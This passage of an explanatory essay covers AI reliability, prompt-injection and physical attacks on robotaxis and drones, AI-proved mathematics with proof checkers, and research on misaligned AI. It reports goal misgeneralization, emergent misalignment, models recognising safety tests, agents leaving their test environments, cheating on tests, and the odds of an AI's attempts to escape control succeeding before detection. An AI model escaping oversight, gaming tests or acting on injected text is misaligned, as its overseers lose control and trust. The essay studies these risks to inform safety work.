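It is less clear that size or general ability is the reason. The strongest coding attacker had a success rate of 19% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 91% against Claude Opus 5, a larger model. When the models operated a computer through its screen, however, the rate was 2.3% for Sonnet 5 and 0.2% for Opus 5. Differences between companies were also large. On the fixed set, the best model from another company had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most other companies' models had rates between 24% and 53%. This suggests that training and safeguards aimed at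 the problem matter a great deal, though differences in how the companies' models were accessed may account for some of the gap.

The evidence suggests progress against familiar attacks, but it doesn't show that greater capability alone will make models robust. KataGo was far better at Go than any human and still had a weakness that amateurs could avoid. Attackers also improve, and the stronger coding attacker raised the overall success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9% to 57% on the same scenarios.

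### Interference with cars and robots

Physical attacks can be much simpler. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed put until someone removed the cones.

The protesters were exploiting a safety feature, since a car should stop when it can't interpret its surroundings. A car that ignored strange cones would be harder to sabotage but more dangerous near road works, where Waymo's cars have already driven into closed lanes. A fallback that triggers easily prevents some accidents but also lets outsiders disable the system.

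Altered or misleading signs could cause worse failures than a halt. In a 2018 experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a road-sign classifier classified it as a speed limit sign in about 85% of video frames from a moving car. The classifier was a small research model, and a modern robotaxi can also check its map and other sensors. More recently, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used a form of prompt injection, showing that written commands on signs could redirect drones and robotic vehicles controlled by models that read text in camera images.

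A physical attacker usually has to be present, can affect only a few machines at a time and risks getting caught. These limits reduce the danger to a fleet, but not to people in or near a car under attack.

### Making attacks less worthwhile

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage even when an attack succeeds. David C favours such restrictions and discusses a simple rule that an agent reading a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. Under this rule, an agent could summarise an email from outside the company but not forward internal files in response. However, The Record reports that the rule's author accepted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

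Attackers also have costs. Suppose it costs $20,000 to develop an attack that works on 1% of agents and earns $500 each time it succeeds. The attacker has to reach 4,000 agents to break even. If better training cuts the success rate to 0.1%, that number rises to 40,000, and if a payment limit also cuts the gain to $50, it rises to 400,000. Imperfect defences can therefore stop much ordinary crime. They are less useful against a government or a competitor with one valuable target and a large budget.

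Failed attempts can also give an attacker away. David C recommends logging unusual or failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack. Logging helps only when the attacker practices on the operator's system. An attacker who practices on a private copy of the model can arrive with a finished attack, as the Go expert did.

People are easy to deceive too. In 2024 Americans reported to the FBI about $2.8 billion in losses from business email compromise, in which criminals typically impersonate a colleague or supplier to get a payment. An agent that can be fooled may still be an improvement on the clerk who now pays the invoices. But people and agents fall for different things, and text that a clerk would never see may control an agent. The same attack can also fool many copies of an agent. Anthropic points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand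 inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

Abstention is only a partial defense. Even Rejectron may have to reject everything an adversary sends, so an attacker who only wants to stop the work would still succeed, as the protesters did with their cones.

### Tasks where someone gains from failure

Attackers complicate the break-even rule for dropping reviews, because their behaviour can depend on whether anyone is checking. Suppose one message in 100,000 contains a successful attack, and each one costs the operator $10,000. The expected loss is 10 cents a message, so a $1 review isn't worthwhile. If attackers then learn that nobody checks, and successful attacks rise to one message in 1,000, the expected loss becomes $10 a message.

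The limit on trustworthy autonomy is therefore lower for work in which strangers supply the input and profit from a wrong decision, especially if they can easily keep trying. Examples are paying invoices, approving refunds and loans, and screening job applications. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring human approval for actions including payments, data exports and destructive actions. Weapons are an extreme case because an enemy has the motive and the budget to look for failures.

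An agent doing similar work on trusted material can be allowed more autonomy. A company might let an agent summarise the company's own archived reports unsupervised but require approval before the same agent acts on an email from outside. Screening for diabetic eye disease also carries less of this risk, since patients seldom gain from a wrong diagnosis. For prescription renewals, the risk depends on the drug. Few people would lie to get more blood pressure tablets, but some would lie to get opioids. Utah's pilot excludes controlled substances.

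## Whether research is unfamiliar work by nature

One argument for a limit on trustworthy AI autonomy applies to research in particular. A discovery is by definition missing from the training data, and learned systems fail on what their data did not represent. On this view, they can help researchers but can't make discoveries alone.

Yet in 2026 AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The argument's main mistake is about what lies outside the training data.

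### Nearly every input is extrapolation

One exact definition of an unfamiliar input is geometric. A 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image is a list of 10,000 brightness values, so it is a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. The convex hull of a training set is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its points. Predicting for a point inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting for a point outside it is extrapolation.

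Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue from theory and experiments that in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost surely falls outside the convex hull of the training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional space is near its edge. If a smaller square is centered inside a larger one and its sides are 90% as long, it covers 81% of the area. In 100 dimensions, the matching inner cube fills only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about one part in 38,000.

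Classifying an ordinary new photograph of a cat is therefore extrapolation, and image classifiers do it well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation, defined this way, is a doubtful indicator of how well a system generalizes.

How far a case lies outside the hull may matter more. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images fall outside the hull of the training images, but only to a "significant yet limited" extent. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that for certain smooth functions, a learner can make stable predictions some way beyond the region its data came from. With a single variable, predicting outside that region slows learning drastically, because the error shrinks as a power of the effort instead of exponentially. With infinitely many variables, the error shrinks as a power both inside and outside the region,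 so going outside slows learning less.

Research therefore requires extrapolation, but so does sorting holiday photographs. The definition that fits robotaxis depends on which conditions the training data represented. A research question can be mostly familiar by that standard, because the field's definitions, methods and earlier results are in the data and only the answer is missing.

### New results from familiar steps

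In mathematics, known moves can lead to an unknown answer. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every step follows one of those rules, so no single step is new. If a proof has 20 steps and each is one of 50 standard moves, there are about 10³⁴ possible sequences, and the difficulty is finding one that works.

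Much of AI's earlier success looked like this. By late May 2025, a team of mathematicians had tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved the best known solution on 23 and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months of work. A later result from Anthropic was more substantial. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Drawing on decades of earlier research, an unreleased version of Claude raised the minimum share known to lie on it from 41.6% to 67.2%.

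A system can fail at a new combination of familiar things, as with the road worker holding a stop sign. But if the steps of research are familiar, whether a system can do research depends on how well it searches for and combines those steps.

A defender of the argument could reply that great discoveries need a new idea, not just a long enough search. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them seems to require a new type of mathematics or a new link between previously unconnected areas. Williams (2026) quotes this remark, made eight months before the proof, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

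### The proofs of 2026

The solved problems include:

- the Unique Games Conjecture, that a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once is extremely hard even if a poor approximation will do;
- L = BPL, that random choices add no power to a computer with very little memory;
- the Riemann hypothesis;
- VP ≠ VNP, that a quantity called the permanent of a matrix, unlike the similar-looking determinant, can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications;
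- one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups.

| Result | Who proved it | Human guidance | Ideas in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games | OpenAI's model, October | Probably little | A strange new construction |
| L = BPL | OpenAI's model, October | Probably little | Almost nobody had understood the proof at release |
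| Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge with Claude, November | Months of expert work | Too long and rough to judge yet |
| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic's model, then OpenAI's, November | Not described in the expert account below | A difficult "compression" step, then a classic method |
| Case of Cohen–Lenstra | Google DeepMind's agents, December | A mathematician guided the agents | Published only on 2 December |

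The two October results were among 377 that OpenAI released. OpenAI said that most came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), though these two may have been exceptions. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

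The clearest sign of a new idea is in the Unique Games proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a "completely new bizarre code" in it, according to her husband's account in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*. (A code here is a redundant way of writing down an answer, so that a few spot checks reveal errors.) Specialists normally use one of two other codes, and she compared the authors to aliens. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it. The same release answered a 2007 question about quantum computers with the opposite of what most specialists had expected, so the model wasn't just confirming what the field already believed.

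*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proving VP ≠ VNP through a highly nontrivial step that shortens something, followed by diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization builds an object that differs from each item on a list in at least one place. Both companies' proofs seem to use these two steps.

The Riemann proof had the most human help. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that number theorists who took a first look found that it draws on much of the field's work over the past 50 years. That leaves open whether it also contains the new mathematics Tao expected. Romero (2026) writes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

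*DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) names Carlo Pagano as the mathematician who guided the agents on the Cohen–Lenstra case.

Experts have been able to understand some AI proofs. One proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that carries most of its consequences for number theory. A mathematician called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). In another case, Aaronson reports that three computer scientists credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas behind a fast method for a basic network problem that had been open for decades. They then verified and simplified the work themselves.

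These results show that learned systems can make discoveries, but the amount of guidance varied too much to tell how often a system could make them alone.

### How a proof checker replaces reliability

A system that usually fails can still produce trustworthy results if something reliably rejects its failures. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one of 1,000 attempts, and the other 999 look plausible but are wrong. A reviewer who accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones will approve about 50 wrong proofs for each correct one, so 98% of the approved proofs will be wrong. A checker that accepts only one wrong proof in a million will approve about one wrong proof for every 1,000 correct ones.

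Because d, the share of failures caught, is so close to 1, the model's failure rate affects how much computing time the search takes rather than how far people can trust the result. This holds only if failed attempts are also harmless. A failed proof wastes computing time, but a new drug that fails may injure someone before anyone learns that it failed.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked unusually thoroughly. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled it within a day, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false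 proof. One checker took less than half an hour, although finding the proof had taken months (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

None of this requires trusting Claude. The communities ran their checks on an inert copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original could not affect. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he took a similar precaution with Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, running it in an isolated environment because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

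Human proofs have no such check unless someone writes them in a formal language. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours of its release.

### What the checker leaves open

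Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. People would discover that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. Making the statement too weak would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

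Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code stated the main theorem.

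The written argument can also differ from the formal one. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not match the written proof. The Lean check was therefore not evidence that the written proof is correct. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof.

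Checkers can also have bugs. Lean has had some that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to prove something false. This weakens the arithmetic about one error in a million, because a model that makes millions of attempts against the same checker behaves like an attacker and may find a flaw in the checker more easily than a real proof. Using several independent checkers, as with the Riemann proof, makes such flaws much harder to exploit. When Aaronson wrote, no AI result with a Lean certificate had been retracted, though several without one had.

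Even a correct proof of the right statement may not give mathematicians what they want. Aaronson expects them to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which will probably take years. A proof checker is enough if the purpose of research is to know that something is true, but understanding why it is true still requires a judgment that no program makes.

### Research whose product is a judgment

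Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Someone has to decide which question matters, whether an experiment tests it, and which of 50 findings belongs in the summary.

In Hong's study of tasks from Epoch AI, every model fell short of the standard for employees. When doing research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to review their own work would not have helped much. In hand grading, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the employee standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

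*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgment more directly by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match the model's score about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would match it more often, so it isn't certain that the model had any skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models showed no visible improvement on this test over the months in which they solved famous problems in mathematics.

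A weak judge is a poor filter for proposals. Suppose one proposal in ten is good. If a judge is right 60% of the time, on good and bad proposals alike, 14% of the proposals it accepts will be good, up from 10%. If it is right 77% of the time, 27% will be good. This is only an illustration, because TASTE measures choices between pairs. People filter proposals better than models do, but far less reliably than Lean filters proofs.

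The expert labels are opinions rather than results, so a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right. The human score shows that experts often disagree with each other too. This kind of work is difficult because nobody has a quick way of finding out who was right.

Where researchers can measure success, AI agents do much better, even in the same field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattering the user, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. An agent can try a method, measure the failure and try again, much as a model can with Lean. The measurement is a weaker check than Lean, though, because a method may lower the score for deception without removing deception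 that the score misses. Someone also had to choose and define the ten failures first.

Companies already delegate a good deal of research to AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, so the figure does not measure how much Claude could do unsupervised. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it may be too high if those models share the preference for AI output that Epoch found. Even so, it is hard to doubt that Claude's share grew.

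### Other explanations for the pattern

In the results so far, AI succeeds at research where an easy, trustworthy check exists and does worse where none does. The check may not be the only cause of this difference.

Training could explain much of it. Developers can automatically reward a model for each answer that a program confirms, so models get enormous practice in mathematics and code. That practice would lower f in those fields, in addition to the checker raising d, so models would do better there even with the checker switched off. OpenAI's October papers allow a rough test, since more than half of the 722 came without Lean code. By 12 November the company had withdrawn three, all without Lean code, over a misplaced sign. That is under 1% of the unchecked papers, which suggests the model is fairly reliable without a checker, but few people had read them closely. According to Quanta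 Magazine's *Transformation*, one specialist in black holes found several papers in his area too vague to count as proofs, so the withdrawals probably understate the problems.

The two explanations have different consequences for delegation. If practice matters most, models could become good at any work where developers can find a way to score practice attempts, and they might keep the skill when no score is available. If the check matters most, people will still need a check each time they delegate. Williams raises the less hopeful possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding.

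Companies also publish selectively, announcing the problems their models solve, whereas Epoch and TASTE counted every task. Comparing famous proofs with average scores on ordinary work therefore exaggerates the gap. AlphaEvolve's record of 23 improvements in 67 attempts is fairer evidence because it includes the failures.

Finally, when a model attempts a famous conjecture, mathematicians have already decided that the question matters, stated it precisely and often spent decades building tools for it. An analyst at Epoch has to do more of this work. Moshkovitz imagines a future that would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with vision and creative ideas that AI could help to check and carry out. In that future, people would still choose the questions, a skill close to what TASTE measures.

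TASTE and the study by Chen and colleagues come closest to separating these explanations, because both concern AI safety research. The contrast between them counts against the idea that models fail at research just because its subject is new. But it doesn't show whether checking or practice makes the difference, because tasks that a program can score make both easier. A better test would train models on scored research tasks in one field, then ask them to choose between proposals in another field whose outcomes are known but were never published.

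## Whether failure under novelty makes misaligned AI more or less dangerous

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues a goal other than the one its developers or users intended. If that goal is harmful, failure in unfamiliar situations could protect people by making the system worse at achieving it. But systems also learn good behaviour from data, and that behaviour can fail in unfamiliar situations too.

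### Competence and goals

A new situation can undermine a system's competence, its goal, both or neither. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, a guide program visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a guide that always took a wrong order. The agent could observe that it was losing points, but it kept following the guide, steering skilfully around obstacles, and scored worse than if it had done nothing.

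Three examples in the table come from their experiments. The fourth comes from *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models after extra training on bad examples.

| | Competence carries over | Competence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal carries over | An agent trained to collect apples and dodge monsters in 100-step games also plays 200-step games well | The sphere agent sees its surroundings upside down and gets stuck |
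| Intended goal fails | The sphere agent skilfully follows the wrong guide and loses points | A language model trained on insecure code gives harmful answers, contradicts itself and gets worse at school maths |

The stuck agent might belong in either row, because nobody can tell its goal from its behaviour. Incompetence can therefore hide a bad goal, which may show only after developers make the system more capable.

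### Why incompetence could protect people

An AI system would be doing something new if it tried to take control of computers, money or institutions and keep control against human opposition. A system that often fails in unfamiliar cases would probably fail at this too. It would also get little safe practice, because a failed attempt to escape human control can alert the people in charge, unlike a failed proof, which only wastes computing time.

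Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, people notice a failed attempt with probability w, and they shut the system down for good as soon as they notice one. If the system keeps trying, the chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it is

s / (s + (1 − s) × w)

A misaligned AI that keeps making attempts may succeed before people notice a failed one. If one attempt in 100 would succeed and people notice half the failures, the chance of this is about 2%. If they notice only one failure in 20, it is about 17%. If half the attempts would succeed, it is 67% even when people notice half the failures.

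Operators are also less likely to give an unreliable system the opportunity to cause harm. An operator who follows the break-even rule will keep reviewing an agent that often fails, and has good reason not to let it make large payments or run important equipment alone.

However, a harmful plan that is new to a model may still consist of familiar steps. For example, models get a lot of practice writing code, and some of the same skills are useful for breaking into computers. In 2026, AI agents left their test environments and entered other systems, which is evidence against assuming that they are incompetent in unfamiliar situations.

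The warning is also uncertain. Current monitors miss many failures, and people may not act on the ones they notice. A system that could judge its chances of success might wait until they improved, leaving no clumsy failures to notice.

### Skill that outlasts the intended goal

The best-known example of a goal failing while skill carries over is from CoinRun, a simple video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to run past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favor learning one goal over the other.

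In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. Langosco and colleagues think such failures might be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes that an incompetent one would reach only by accident.

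In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but the developers had to know that the coin's position mattered. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that two goals may produce identical behaviour throughout training and differ only in unfamiliar situations. More training data of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

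An agent's growing skill can create the unfamiliar situation. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was skilled, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave some trees standing, but in a version where a cleared forest never grew back, it could not recover.

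These agents are small and old. Brown and Young (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale, though still with toy mazes, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find one object, or one object and then another, and gave them choices between pairs of objects in 276 new environments. The agents hadn't been trained on how to choose, but their choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach first more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

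This weakens the assumption that systems behave randomly in unfamiliar situations. Their behavior may also be partly predictable, because Brown and Young could forecast many of these preferences from an agent's training history. It is unclear whether anyone could do the same for a large language model, whose training history is far more complicated.

### Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

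Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts more broadly that at some point an AI's skills will carry over far beyond its training while its good behaviour breaks down, a change he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects this because many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately and planning well, but nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards what people want. He compares this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants. Many people use condoms even though they now understand that goal well enough to pursue it deliberately.

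*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay, explains how the difference could arise. Suppose a flaw in the training data teaches a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. If the model uses such an answer to design a bridge, the design won't work, and the model can trace the mistake and correct it. Suppose another flaw teaches the model to be nice but also to make people dependent on it. Even if the model notices this tendency, there is no comparable failure to show that the tendency is wrong, so whether the model tries to change depends on what it already values.

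The same essay argues that training for general skill needs less precision. A badly built training environment usually still teaches a model something useful, even when the model learns to cheat, but a badly built test of kindness may teach it to flatter the scorer.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes reviews the debate. Quintin Pope, one of Soares's critics, thinks human evolution is poor evidence for a sudden jump in AI. He argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on so much knowledge, which language models can already do. Byrnes replies that progress also requires judging which ideas make sense and building on them, so systems that learned to do this well could still go far beyond human knowledge. Another critic, Beren Millidge, argues that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities, the opposite of Soares's claim. Byrnes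 thinks the two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of human supervision, and he is mostly pessimistic.

Supervision seems to be the deciding factor. While people keep testing and correcting a system's behaviour, its values also get outside feedback. If the system learns and acts alone for a long time, it loses that feedback, but physical results still correct its engineering.

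Today's models give some evidence against the strongest version of Soares's claim. Anthropic's automated researchers found a way to reduce deception that still worked in a different kind of test and on a model 4.5 times as large. The draft essay *Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?* says current language models are much friendlier than its author would have expected from models this capable, although they flatter users and cheat on programming tests.

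Good test results wouldn't reassure Soares, who predicted that systems would do better and better on alignment tests before the turn, creating a false sense of security. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. If he is right that good behaviour would look the same whether or not the turn is coming, such behaviour is weak evidence against his claim, but it can't support the claim either.

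### Emergent misalignment

Extra training on a narrow subject can change a language model's behaviour well beyond that subject. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without mentioning the security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers to eight selected questions were harmful, compared with 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

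One explanation is that the model treats the bad code as evidence of what kind of author to imitate, and then imitates that author everywhere. "Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace" tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model. It found a pattern of internal activity that was present before the extra training and seemed to represent such an author. Removing the pattern throughout the extra training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without the extra training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

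Other follow-ups suggest that the effect is common but hard to describe with a single number. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a larger model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting its internal activity towards honesty then lowered the rate to 21–24%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate changes substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that researchers still disagree about the cause.

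These results are a reason not to rely on good behaviour surviving further training, but many of the models would make poor schemers. Graham and colleagues asked each model 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and counted how many incompatible positions it took. Leading models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, while a model trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4. Asked 20 times who it was, the insecure-code model gave five incompatible identities. Another model, trained on facts that match Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who it was.

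A system whose goal changes from one run to the next would struggle to carry out a long plan. General damage to a model's abilities may explain some of the inconsistency, since the insecure-code model's score on school maths fell from 94% to 78%. But it can't explain all of it, because the Hitler model also contradicted itself and its maths score didn't fall.

The inconsistency may also come from the artificial training. Graham and colleagues trained other models to give politically slanted answers about economics. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary data, these models became as consistent as the original. They ran only a few such tests, but if real training accidentally included some harmful examples among many good ones, the model might be more consistent than the laboratory models, and so more dangerous if it were misaligned.

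### Bias, variance and the "hot mess"

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had proposed that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent, so that a powerful AI might be a "hot mess" instead of single-mindedly pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for evidence by splitting models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

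Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose a system should set a room to 20 degrees. If it always chooses 22, its squared error is 4, all of which is bias, and its error-incoherence is 0. If it chooses 18 or 22 at random, its average squared error is also 4, but its average setting is correct, so all the error is variance and the error-incoherence is 1.

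For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this formula designed for probabilities. They usually asked a model each question at least 30 times. Bias was the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer, and variance was the average distance between the individual answers and that average. For programming, they based both measures on which software tests each attempt passed.

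The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The longer these models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

The effect of model size was less clear. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest ones, the share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than how to get there reliably.

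Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. In their example, an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry that developers will reward bad goals by mistake, and think this problem deserves relatively more attention.

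Their measure has drawn several criticisms. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a share doesn't show how much bias remains. Suppose one system makes a harmful error in one of every 1,000 tasks, and 1% of those errors are consistent. Another makes a harmful error in one of every million tasks, and 10% are consistent. The first looks more like a hot mess, but it makes 100 times as many consistent errors. In a reply, the paper's side accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

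*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about reasoning length. On many questions, a long argument may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering them.

The most damaging criticism concerns model size. Graham and colleagues show that when a model's most common answer to a multiple-choice question is right, the measure counts practically all its error as variance. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore scores 1, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scores only 0.125. So a model can seem less coherent just because it has become more accurate. Graham and colleagues also used the study's own data to calculate four other measures, such as how often two answers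 to the same question disagree, and all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three model families.

The data don't show that larger models are messier in the ordinary sense. The link between messiness and reasoning length is better supported, but its cause is uncertain.

A commenter on RobertM's essay suggests how such measurements could still bear on Soares's prediction. If a system keeps its skill in new situations but loses its good goals, its failures there should mostly be consistent, because it would pursue the wrong goal effectively. Random failures would be some evidence against the prediction. That evidence is weak so far, because most of the tests were exam questions and programming tasks, and a deceptive system could look friendly while researchers measured it. Sohl-Dickstein, replying to critics, expects measured trends to predict the errors of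 superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. Preferring measured trends is reasonable in general, provided they measure the right thing.

### Accidents, safety tests and AI supervisors

A harmful failure needn't involve a bad goal. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that agents from 11 model families sometimes failed at tasks they could do, because they drifted from the sequence of steps that usually works. An agent that drifts while managing a power grid could do as much damage as a malicious one.

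Bad actions also don't always follow from a worked-out plan. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading models in 35 simulated scenarios that tempted them to misbehave. In the full version of the scenarios, Gemini 3 Flash took misaligned actions in 54.6% of runs, but its written reasoning was fully strategic in only 30% of its responses. At least 45% of its misaligned runs therefore lacked fully strategic reasoning, and a monitor that looks only for signs of scheming would miss many of them. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein also considers it possible to lose control of a collection of hot messes.

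Safety tests may miss a model's bad goals because the tests differ from real use. A model might behave well in every test and badly afterwards, either because its good behaviour doesn't carry over or because it recognises the tests. Unreliability can make such a model easier to catch. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it takes a situation to be real, and mistakes one test in 100 for real use. A thousand tests will then almost certainly expose it. If it makes that mistake only once in 100,000 tests, a thousand tests have about a 1% chance of exposing it.

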